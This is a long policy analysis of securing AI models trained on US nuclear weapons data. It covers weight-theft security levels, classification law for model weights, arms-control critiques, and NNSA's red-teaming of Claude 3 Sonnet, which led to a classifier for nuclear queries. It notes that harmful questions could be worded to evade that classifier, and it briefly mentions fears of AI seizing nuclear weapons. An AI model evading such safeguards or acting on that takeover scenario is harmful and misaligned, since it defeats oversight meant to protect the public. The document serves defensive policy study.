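The risk of leakage depends mainly on whether a company receives anything that a classified model learned. A partnership adds little risk if the company supplies a model and gets nothing back, but Wentz's concern applies in full if the company gets improved weights, detailed logs or the right to maintain the system remotely. Wentz recommends keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories even when they share other data with partners, which would avoid much of the problem.

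### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, drawn up for companies that build the most advanced AI models, rates security by the attackers it should stop. Security Level 1, or SL1, is for amateurs, and SL2 is for professionals who take easy opportunities. The higher levels are more relevant to warhead models:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of security |
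|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A model trained on warhead data would be a top-priority target, so SL5 is the right standard. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

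Nobody has published a security level (SL) rating for NNSA. The weapons laboratories already have cleared staff, armed guards and isolated networks, which private companies would find hard to match. But the levels are cumulative, so a good air gap doesn't compensate for poor control of insiders. Los Alamos in 1993 would have failed at SL3, because one employee could copy the weapons codes without anyone noticing for years.

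Warhead models also differ from the ones RAND considered. RAND assumed that a model would have to be available online to customers, which makes it hard to isolate. A warhead model has no outside customers, so it should be easier to isolate. RAND also assumed that the file would be very large, which makes theft slower and easier to spot, but a surrogate's file isn't. At a limit of 1 megabyte a second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks, while stealing a small surrogate would take less than a minute.

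Two newer publications bring SL5 closer to something an engineer could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It is designed to withstand an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The whole network would be air-gapped, and the weights would be kept in a smaller "enclave" within it, housed in a single building. Only approved code could run in the enclave. A physical limit on the outgoing connection would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if the other defences failed, and staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted drives.

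These rules would make it difficult to train a model like Chandler, because each laboratory has to send out its weights after every round, which is 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. A connection fast enough for this is also fast enough to steal the model, since each transfer is a complete copy. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their limit, and suggest that some kinds might work if couriers carried updates between sites once a day. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row, or whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. Vetting is less of a problem for NNSA because the government does it, although Lee had also passed government vetting.

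RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, at least about running finished models. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with one-way data links and mathematically checked components, and concludes that engineers could build them now with proven technology. The facilities are still only a proposal, and RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. They would have few connections, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software would make it harder for NNSA to retrain its models often and keep up with industry, as it wants to do.

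### What each safeguard costs

NNSA could also reduce the harm from a theft by changing what it trains and where it keeps the result. The price depends heavily on the kind of model:

| Safeguard | Language model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Look up documents instead of training on them | Large benefit, modest cost | Not available, short of running the full code |
| One narrow model per compartment | Less to steal, but weaker answers across subjects | Less to steal, but misses some interactions between parts |
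| Leave out design-critical data | Works for factories and inspection, not for designers | Removes the purpose of a warhead surrogate |
| Run the model only where it was trained | Other sites have to send questions | The same, but usually cheaper |
| Test for leakage before any transfer | Useful, but can miss things | Little use |

The laboratories can keep warhead secrets out of the weights by having a model retrieve documents when someone asks a question, instead of training it on them. The main argument for training is that commercial models don't know enough about weapons work, but retrieval also supplies the data they lack. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the Chandler project, told Sandia Lab News that commercial models often fall short on the laboratories' questions because they have never seen this specialised data. Training may still be better for spotting a pattern spread across thousands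 of documents, too many for any search to return at once. NNSA could find out how much better by giving the same questions to both systems, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

Surrogates have no such substitute. The nearest equivalent is to run the weapons code each time, which means giving up the speed.

**Training one narrow model per compartment** limits the loss from any one theft, and for surrogates it can also save computing. With ten values per input, a surrogate with eight inputs has 100 million combinations to cover, while two surrogates with four inputs each have 20,000 in total. The smaller surrogates miss any effect that depends on inputs from both groups, such as a thickness that matters only at a certain temperature. Designers can partly solve this by feeding one model's output into the other, but then someone needs access to both. Language models lose more by being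 narrow, because much of their appeal is in connecting a production record with an old test report that the factory's staff would never have seen.

**Leaving out design-critical data** suits work that doesn't need it. An assistant that checks paperwork, schedules repairs or looks for cracks in ordinary metal parts can do without warhead dimensions. The AI behind Aires Tide helped engineers lay out a vehicle, and nobody has reported that it was trained on warhead data. However, an assistant for warhead designers would be of little use without design data. Deciding what to leave out is also hard, because several facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

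**Laboratories could run models only where they were trained.** The weights would stay at that site, and people elsewhere would send in questions and receive answers. For a surrogate, each exchange is a few numbers, so the delay is small. But other laboratories couldn't examine the model's internals, retrain it or combine it with their own. That would hinder projects like Chandler and some of the collaboration the Amazon cloud is meant to support. It might help with certification, though, by keeping the rival laboratories' checks independent.

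Before transferring a model, staff would try to extract known secrets from it and block the transfer if they succeeded. This costs little compared with training, and it would catch careless mistakes, such as an open model that someone had trained starting from classified weights. Extracting a secret is good evidence that a model is unsafe to move, but failing to extract one is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a model can memorise one important document and hardly anything else. The test is nearly useless for a surrogate, because its ordinary answers are themselves secret.

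For language models, retrieval looks like the best starting point. It keeps most of the benefit and avoids the worst loss, so NNSA should have to show what training adds before it puts weapon documents into the weights. Surrogates have no similar option, because whatever makes one useful to a designer would also help a thief. The laboratories can keep each surrogate narrow, hold it at one site and watch for unusual numbers of queries. They could also delete more surrogates when projects end. Nearly all the expense of making one is in the simulation runs, and the laboratory has to store the results of those securely anyway, so it can train the network again if anyone needs it.

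## When does the law treat a trained model as a nuclear secret?

Under US law, a trained model is a nuclear secret if its weights contain or reveal Restricted Data, no matter who trained it. This test is easy to apply to a warhead surrogate, but much harder for a language model that learned from a few secret files among thousands of ordinary ones. DOE does not seem to have published guidance on how to decide.

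### Born secret

Most government information is secret only if an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. It follows from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers "all data" on nuclear weapon design and certain other subjects, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category, as the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* explains. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976 and had his work classified by the government.

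Having such an idea isn't a crime. A person breaks the law by communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help another country. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break this law.

DOE's own rules are less absolute than the doctrine's name suggests. Under Part 1045 of its regulations, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is only presumed secret until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. The director has to consider whether releasing it would significantly help an adversary build or improve a weapon, and whether it is already apparent to knowledgeable people. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it.

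### The Progressive case

The best-known court test of the doctrine began in February 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* sent DOE an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked the department to check its accuracy. The writer, Howard Morland, said all of it came from unclassified sources. DOE replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

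In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government accepted that some of the facts in the article were public, but argued that nobody had put them together before. Judge Warren agreed that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in the public literature. He didn't think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, while a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. On 26 March he temporarily banned publication.

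The ban lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that already revealed the secret. DOE classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter from Charles Hansen, a member of the public, explaining the secret. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

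The case settled little because it never went to a full trial. Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which required him to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal in October with a one-word order, "dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, while Zhang and Henderson point out that it isn't binding. Another judge could still adopt its reasoning, which suits AI well because a language model also combines facts from many scattered sources.

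### Are the weights themselves secret?

Zhang and Henderson, who study law and AI at Princeton, argue that an open model may be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear weapon information from its weights. If the developer can stop the model from revealing that information, they think perhaps only its outputs would be secret. This separates open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguards, from models that a company runs on its own computers behind a filter.

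DOE's rules support the argument about open weights. Part 1045 distinguishes information, meaning the facts themselves, from "matter", meaning whatever holds them, including electronic data in any form. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. A file of weights is clearly matter, and experiments on memorisation show that it can contain its training data. The word "reveals" also covers a surrogate model that stores no single simulation but reproduces the pattern in all of them.

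The same definition is a problem for the argument about guarded models. A filter doesn't change what is in the weights, just as locking a secret report in a safe doesn't declassify it. The filter makes the company less likely to communicate Restricted Data, which matters for the criminal offence. But if the weights contain a weapon secret, DOE could treat the file as classified even if no customer ever sees the secret.

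Zhang and Henderson's distinction works better for a model that doesn't contain a secret but could derive one. A model trained only on open physics is like Phillips, who was not himself a secret even though his design was. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that contains secrets, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model reproduced it from its training data or derived it.

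DOE also has rules for public facts that become classified in combination. In classification by *association*, a few facts combine into a classified statement. For example, one open report might name a material and another might name a part, while the fact that the part is made of that material is classified. In classification by *compilation*, a large number of similar items become classified because of how someone selected or arranged them, or how complete the set is. Compilation can also raise the classification level, for example from Confidential to Secret.

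Training resembles compilation, since engineers select the examples and the model captures what those examples have in common. But DOE wrote its rules on compilations for collections that a reviewer can read. A reviewer can't read a model's weights, and would have to go by the training data or by tests of the model. A reviewer can classify a compilation only if one of DOE's classification guides covers it; otherwise, the director decides.

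Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret. But engineers can't readily separate those weights from the rest, and Part 1045 doesn't allow separate markings for the parts of a compilation, so the whole file would carry the same label.

### What DOE has published about models

The closest thing to public guidance is the Department of Energy's policy *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, approved in December 2025. Staff must follow the markings on any data they use to train a model, and must control access to the model according to how sensitive the data are. If they aren't sure whether something is classified, they must ask an expert before entering it. But the policy doesn't apply to research or to AI in national security systems, which probably excludes most weapons work. It also has no rule for classifying a trained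 model's weights.

In March, the office that oversees classification across the government issued a notice prohibiting staff from putting classified information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or outside their agency's control (ISOO, 2026). The notice sorts AI systems by how they take in and pass on information, and doesn't cover secrets a model has already learned. It also concerns secrets classified under a presidential order, which is separate from the system for Restricted Data.

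The Department of Energy (DOE) may have an unpublished rule on trained models in one of its classification guides. The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 classification guides, and agencies have to limit access to DOE's guides to people who need them.

If no guide applies, a reviewer has to send the model to the Office of Classification. The director then has 30 days to find existing guidance that fits, or 90 days in total to make a new decision. Until then, the laboratory must protect the model as at least Secret Restricted Data. This default is cautious, but the review is slow for an agency that wants to retrain its models often.

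Laboratories may be able to avoid the delay by treating unreviewed material as a "working paper", protected at the highest level it might need. A reviewer must examine it once it leaves the group that made it, goes into permanent files, or goes more than 180 days without a change. A model that engineers retrain every month might never reach the 180-day limit, so it would be well protected without anyone having determined what it contains.

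These rules may become temporary. The Department of Energy (DOE) rule *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), from May, would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless DOE extended it. DOE withdrew the rule in July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 1045 expired, the Atomic Energy Act would still apply, but the procedures for deciding what the Act covers would be gone.

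### Three test cases

**A surrogate trained on a classified weapons code** is the easiest case. DOE presumes that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, and a warhead surrogate is a functional description in a new form. Each training run would already be classified, and a reviewer could classify the weights at the same level or higher.

Whether a surrogate is secret depends on what its weights reveal, so one trained on a secret code may not be secret itself. The code may be secret because of only some of what it can calculate. If engineers used it to train a surrogate for the properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure, which DOE generally presumes are unclassified, the surrogate might not be secret.

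A language model fine-tuned on mixed files is harder to classify. Suppose a laboratory trains one on 990 open documents and ten that are Secret Restricted Data. With paper files, staff could put the secret passages in a separate appendix and share the rest, but they can't separate the secret material from the rest of a model's weights. It is therefore sensible to treat the whole model as Secret Restricted Data.

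Under DOE's definition, the model isn't classified if its weights don't contain or reveal anything from the ten documents. The laboratory might argue that the documents had little effect and that its tests recovered nothing from them. But such tests can miss a secret, and if a reviewer wrongly clears the file for release, it can't be recalled. If the model is labeled Restricted Data, the label won't expire automatically after a set number of years.

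The hardest case is an open physics model that predicts something classified. Suppose a university group without a government contract trains a model on public simulations and puts the weights online. A year later, a weapons scientist notices that it correctly predicts how a material behaves in a nuclear explosion. DOE presumes that basic physics is open but material properties under those conditions are classified if they are mainly useful for weapons.

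The scientist can't warn the university group. Under Part 1045, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that something in the open literature is secret or accurate, because others would then know it's right. The Office of Classification can't act alone either, because only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private group has produced. DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but it doesn't have to give details.

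DOE has rarely used this power. The Federation of American Scientists first reported that the only case was SILEX, a uranium enrichment process, but published a correction after current and former DOE officials recalled others, including KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology in the early 1970s. The developers of these technologies still largely controlled them. Classifying a model after thousands of people had downloaded it would be closer to the *Progressive* case, where DOE classified a letter and newspapers printed it anyway.

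It is also unclear whether the university group would have broken the law, since it would need to have had "reason to believe" its model could cause harm. Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer this from the harm itself, as they believe Warren did, especially if a developer had publicly warned about nuclear risks from AI. But DOE had warned the magazine's editors twice before the government sued, so a developer who had received no warning would have a better defence. Counting public warnings against the companies that made them would also give companies a reason to make fewer.

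Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to give small developers a formal way to have their models tested. They add that the Act may override state laws, such as a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for nuclear disasters. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself. Under either proposal, companies still can't easily test a model for secrets they aren't allowed to know.

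### The filter that NNSA and Anthropic built

NNSA and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a partial way around this problem. In April 2024, NNSA's experts began trying, in a top secret environment, to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose what the experts found, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

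After a year of this testing, the two organisations built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* announced it in August 2025. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying questions about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which turned the list into the classifier.

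NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented questions. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from examples that NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA checked whether each was correctly labelled as harmful or benign, and Anthropic then adjusted the system and repeated the process. NNSA could do this without telling the company whether any technical answer was right.

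Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful questions, never flagged a benign one, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the questions correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test questions were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain about 219 harmful questions and 81 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The classifier made no errors on about 80 benign questions, but it could still wrongly flag 1 per cent or more of innocent conversations. That would matter in real use because nearly all nuclear conversations are innocent. If 100 out of 100,000 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but at a 1 per cent error rate it would also flag about 1,000 innocent ones.

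Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. Software that summarises several flagged conversations together then correctly identified these ones as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the staff were writing deliberately alarming questions, and a careful weapons engineer might word theirs to avoid suspicion.

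According to the partners, government expertise improved a commercial product without any exchange of secrets. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The approach works only where a company controls the computers running the model, so it would do nothing for an open physics model or a stolen one. It would also be of little use on NNSA's own weapons models, because it was built to flag the kind of questions warhead designers ordinarily ask.

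## What have arms-control experts and watchdog groups said?

Most outside comment on AI and nuclear weapons is about launch decisions or the misuse of commercial chatbots, which NNSA and Anthropic built their classifier to reduce. Only a few experts have mentioned the theft of a model trained on stockpile stewardship data, and only in passing. Others have criticised the weapons laboratories' use of AI for different reasons, such as its secrecy or its likely effect on Russia and China.

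### Launch decisions and chatbots

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington that February of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They listed eight ways to use AI in the nuclear enterprise, from weapons research and maintenance to passing orders to the forces. They considered weapons research, including simulations of nuclear explosions and of weapons' ageing, one of the less risky uses, and systems that advise leaders on nuclear decisions among the riskiest. One panellist said that the slowness of human diplomacy is useful in a crisis because it gives leaders time to hold back.

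This ranking makes sense if the danger is accidental war, because bad advice to a president could lead to catastrophe within minutes, while scientists usually have months or years to catch a bad simulation. It is a poor guide to the risk of theft, because the research models are the ones that would contain design knowledge.

The federation's advice follows the same ranking. It suggests that agencies start with low-risk uses, such as maintenance, and set up "firebreaks" so that nobody can move a support tool into a more sensitive role without fresh review, testing and approval. The aim is to keep such tools away from launch decisions. The federation doesn't propose a similar rule for training data, but one would be useful, since a model that starts out checking factory paperwork could later be trained on warhead designs.

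Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, explained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* how launch decisions became the main topic. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar promises later that year, and in 2024 Biden and President Xi of China made a simpler joint statement. Since then, Vaddi said, much of the discussion outside government has been about how to make those promises meaningful.

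Vaddi, who now works at Sandia and MIT but was speaking personally, did not discuss design models or their theft. Vaddi admitted being unable to keep up with AI specialists on what the technology can do for nuclear policy, and thought many colleagues were in the same position. That may partly explain the gap. Judging the danger of a stolen warhead surrogate requires understanding both machine learning and weapon design, and most people who understand both probably work for the laboratories and can't discuss it freely.

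Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, noticed a similar gap. Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes AI companies' extensive work with the nuclear weapons complex as "less discussed" than their work with the military. It also reports that OpenAI's model at Los Alamos now has access to some of the country's most sensitive weapons data. That access would not by itself put secrets into the model's weights. Keating talked mostly about command and control on the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), recorded after months of reporting. By then Keating was less afraid of AI seizing nuclear weapons than of people using them with AI's help.

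*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) considers a different threat, asking whether a general-purpose model such as a commercial chatbot could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a power plant. Case Lackner and Kara work with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which held two online meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts. The experts thought a model would help most with choosing a target and planning the attack, because it could combine huge numbers of public documents and perhaps fill in blacked-out passages. Case Lackner and Kara deliberately left out weaknesses in the AI systems that nuclear facilities use. Their findings therefore concern criminals who use AI to get at nuclear material, and have little bearing on governments that want to steal an AI model.

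### The closest anyone has come to the theft question

In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and former Joint Staff official, expects AI to speed up warhead design only for countries with a lot of data on how nuclear weapons perform. The United States has the most, and Russia, Britain and France might benefit too, so "the rich will get richer". Long thinks AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread or how arsenals grow in countries without such data. Bajema and Zarka similarly expect the gains to go mainly to advanced states.

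Long's one possible exception is China, which can afford the computers and the modelling but has far fewer test results than the United States or Russia. If it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing, it could improve its designs much faster than the two superpowers did decades ago.

Long does not mention theft, or trained models as a way to obtain the data. Long's reassurance about other countries assumes that a country needs both the data and a large investment in modelling. A stolen surrogate would weaken that reassurance, because it would partly substitute for test results and also provide the results of the modelling investment.

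In another paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives a reason to worry less about stolen knowledge. Panda writes that even before the first test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's scientists knew there was no essential "secret" they could protect to stop other countries from building a bomb. Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. Panda was asking what AI policy can learn from nuclear history, not assessing stewardship models. The argument is good for a first bomb, but weaker for a country that already has the material and wants a smaller or more powerful warhead.

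Panda also wants the government to widen its vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons as AI spreads into command systems. Such vetting would also make sense for anyone able to copy a warhead model, because insiders have been involved in past losses at Los Alamos.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, considered the question by looking at the benefits of digital technology. For its report *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts, including Livermore's director and a former head of NNSA. One interviewee imagined a fully digital American weapons complex. Shaw and colleagues warn that a digital twin of the stockpile would "itself be a potential attack surface" and would need the greatest possible protection. They still consider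 the case for going digital "just as compelling as it is elsewhere".

That comparison is hard to accept, because a car maker that loses a digital copy of its factory may lose money to a competitor for a few years, while a twin of a warhead could help an enemy for decades. Shaw and colleagues don't describe how an attack on the twin might work, and they may have meant sabotage as much as theft. Elsewhere they ask whether data can become vulnerable to a single attack, as military aircraft are when parked "wingtip to wingtip". A model that combines knowledge from many compartments would have that weakness.

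The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has published the most directly worded warning. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) write that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data "poses a novel risk of nuclear weapons proliferation". They are discussing plans to use language models to draft licensing documents for reactors and other nuclear facilities. They fear that weak security in commercial models could expose nuclear technology to countries that lack the know-how to build weapons. The weapons laboratories hold different data and keep it on isolated networks, so the warning applies only partly to stewardship models.

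In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, suggests that the Department of Energy use some of the Genesis Mission's resources for countermeasures and cybersecurity, to keep hackers from stealing scientific breakthroughs. The article's example is biology research that could point the way to biological weapons, but the advice is about dangerous science in general and would also cover model weights. Paying for security out of the research budget also makes a project less likely to put it off, because the cost is included from the start.

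### A further step in computing

Herbert Lin, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is mainly about command and control, takes a calmer view of the laboratories' plans. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American, and people can apply it to everything in weapons, as they can computers. He ranks uses of AI from stupid, such as launching missiles, to benign, such as checking the grammar of a policy memo. The magazine puts the Genesis Mission's nuclear plans between the two, with the plan to link warhead designers more closely with the factories nearer the missile-launching end.

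Lin also warns that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". The warning was mainly about judging whether an attack has happened or is about to, but it would apply just as well to a designer who accepts a surrogate model's output without running the full code.

Some Los Alamos staff hold a view much like Lin's. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, told Vox that "it's just more math". That fairly describes a surrogate, which continues work that the codes began. But it gives little reason to worry less about theft, because earlier advances in computing also made secrets easier to steal. Wen Ho Lee could copy weapons codes and test results onto a few tapes only because the laboratory had already put them on computers.

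### Speed and public scrutiny

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows the Livermore laboratory, fears that AI will speed up weapons work while public oversight stays as slow and limited as it is now. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability also published the group's statement, under the title *Project Genesis at LLNL*. In July 2026, Livermore said it would lead ten first-phase Genesis projects and take part in 19 more. The group complains that the laboratory has not disclosed what each project will cost or which buildings it will use. It also wants to know which projects are connected to classified weapons programmes.

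The group reasons that Livermore's AI work must be mostly about weapons, because weapons activities make up about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027. That share doesn't establish the claim, and some of the projects are on subjects such as particle physics and quantum technology. The group's stronger point is that even basic science projects can strengthen the staff, facilities and models that the weapons programme uses.

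Much of the statement is about safety. An AI tool that summarises safety requirements might get one wrong, and workers could then enter a hazardous area without the right protection. Software that fits more experiments into the schedule could overlook maintenance, staffing or waste. In *Letter to the Editor*, written to a local newspaper, Ziomek complains that DOE talks about speed "as though faster always means better".

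Tri-Valley CAREs wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent checks of the results, a record of their uncertainty, and accountability when a recommendation turns out to be wrong. It worries that more of the reasoning behind weapons work will depend on classified data and private software that outsiders can't examine.

The group doesn't mention theft, and some of its requests could make theft easier. A public list of projects that use classified data would show a foreign intelligence service which projects to target. Most of its requests don't have this problem, because a building's cost or water use reveals nothing about a warhead. For the rest, independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the models and publish general findings.

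### Could faster design feed an arms race?

Under the arms-race argument, AI could drive proliferation even without theft. Arms Control Today (2026) reported in May that NNSA is accelerating both the design and production of weapons through a new rapid capabilities programme. If AI speeds up design further, Russia and China will have a reason to speed up theirs. They can't see how good the American models are, so they may assume the worst. Washington could then cite their progress as a reason to go faster. The result would be vertical proliferation, with all three countries improving their arsenals.

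The collapse of arms control makes this more plausible. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Rose Gottemoeller, who handled arms control at the State Department under President Obama, told Keating that the two countries are getting out of the habit of nuclear diplomacy. In the podcast with Anderson and colleagues, Keating adds that the people who took part in past talks are retiring, and that China's build-up turns a two-country negotiation into a harder three-country one.

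A treaty to slow the race would also be difficult to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, they measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with AI that might escalate a conflict, but verification would be harder for a warhead model, because no laboratory would let foreign inspectors examine it.

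Shaw and colleagues see promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving a fact without revealing the details. A country might use one to show that an object is a real warhead without giving away its design. But a rival wouldn't learn from this what the country's models could design next. Any limits would probably have to apply to things that inspectors can count or detect, such as warheads, missiles and nuclear tests.

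Faster design could also strain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Panda describes the treaty as a bargain in which most countries give up nuclear weapons for good and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The countries that already had nuclear weapons agree to work towards disarmament under Article VI, which commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and on ending the nuclear arms race. A government that has kept its side of the bargain for decades could reasonably ask how the bargain fits with an American plan to develop weapon components in months instead of years.

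This is a fairly weak legal complaint. Article VI requires negotiations but doesn't explicitly prohibit research or new warheads, so a country could argue that it may modernise its arsenal while negotiating. The political complaint is stronger, because the treaty works only as long as countries without nuclear weapons think it is worth keeping. Panda writes, without blaming AI, that the bargain is already under stress. AI is probably a small part of the problem compared with the end of New START, China's build-up, and an American modernisation programme that Shaw and colleagues expect to cost between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

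Some experts think new technology could help arms control instead. One of NTI's interviewees suggested that a weapons complex able to work quickly and cheaply might push rivals to negotiate. In 2006, NNSA made a related proposal to rely less on large stockpiles and more on the ability to produce new weapons when needed. Both ideas require factories that can keep up with the designers, which NNSA doesn't have now. Another interviewee said the central task in calming an arms race is to convince adversaries of "the things we are not going to do". A laboratory that could design almost anything in a few months would make such promises harder to believe.

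Vaddi told ChinaTalk that AI might let the United States manage with fewer nuclear weapons, for example by helping conventional weapons find and destroy mobile missile launchers. This use of AI would not involve warhead design, and it might alarm the countries that own the launchers.

### NNSA's case for going faster

NNSA does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but Charles Ball, who leads its Genesis work, should know their arguments well. He previously handled threat reduction and arms control at the Pentagon, according to Exchange Monitor's *Charles Ball appointed head of AI, Genesis Mission at NNSA*.

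Officials justify the faster pace mainly by pointing to other countries. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Beck, then a nominee for a senior NNSA post, as saying that adversaries were acting "with increasing speed and boldness". Beck also disclosed that NNSA was already using AI to help maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that the United States is modernising its forces at a time when it, Russia and China are nuclear peers for the first time. When NNSA asked companies for help with AI in December 2025, it spoke of keeping "America's strategic edge".

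China is certainly expanding its arsenal, but public evidence that China or Russia uses AI to simulate warheads is much harder to find. At least one of them probably does, because both have weapons codes, powerful computers and scientists who can read the open research on surrogates. But outsiders can't tell how advanced the work is, and American officials who want money for their own programme have a reason to assume it is going well. The officials' reply also does little to rebut the arms-race argument, since each country can cite the others' progress as a reason to hurry.

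Another defence of the Genesis Mission is that AI helps to find secret weapons programmes. The department plans to search satellite images, sensor readings and public records for signs of them, and to trace recovered nuclear material to its source. Some evidence suggests that such searches work. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies used machine learning to look for suspicious trade in nuclear goods. According to Shaw and colleagues, this identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work, and a search of more than 4 million records helped to produce 50 new leads. They don't report how many of the leads involved actual smuggling.

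Better detection would be valuable, and Allison and Herzog say the race between detection and concealment has been overlooked. But the trade search used public data, so NNSA could pursue this kind of work without training any model on warhead designs. Identifying who built a bomb might be an exception, because analysts need some knowledge of weapon design to do this. Detection also helps less with the arms race than with secret programmes, since everyone knows that Russia and China have nuclear weapons. It could still show how fast they are building them, which would give American planners less reason to assume the worst.
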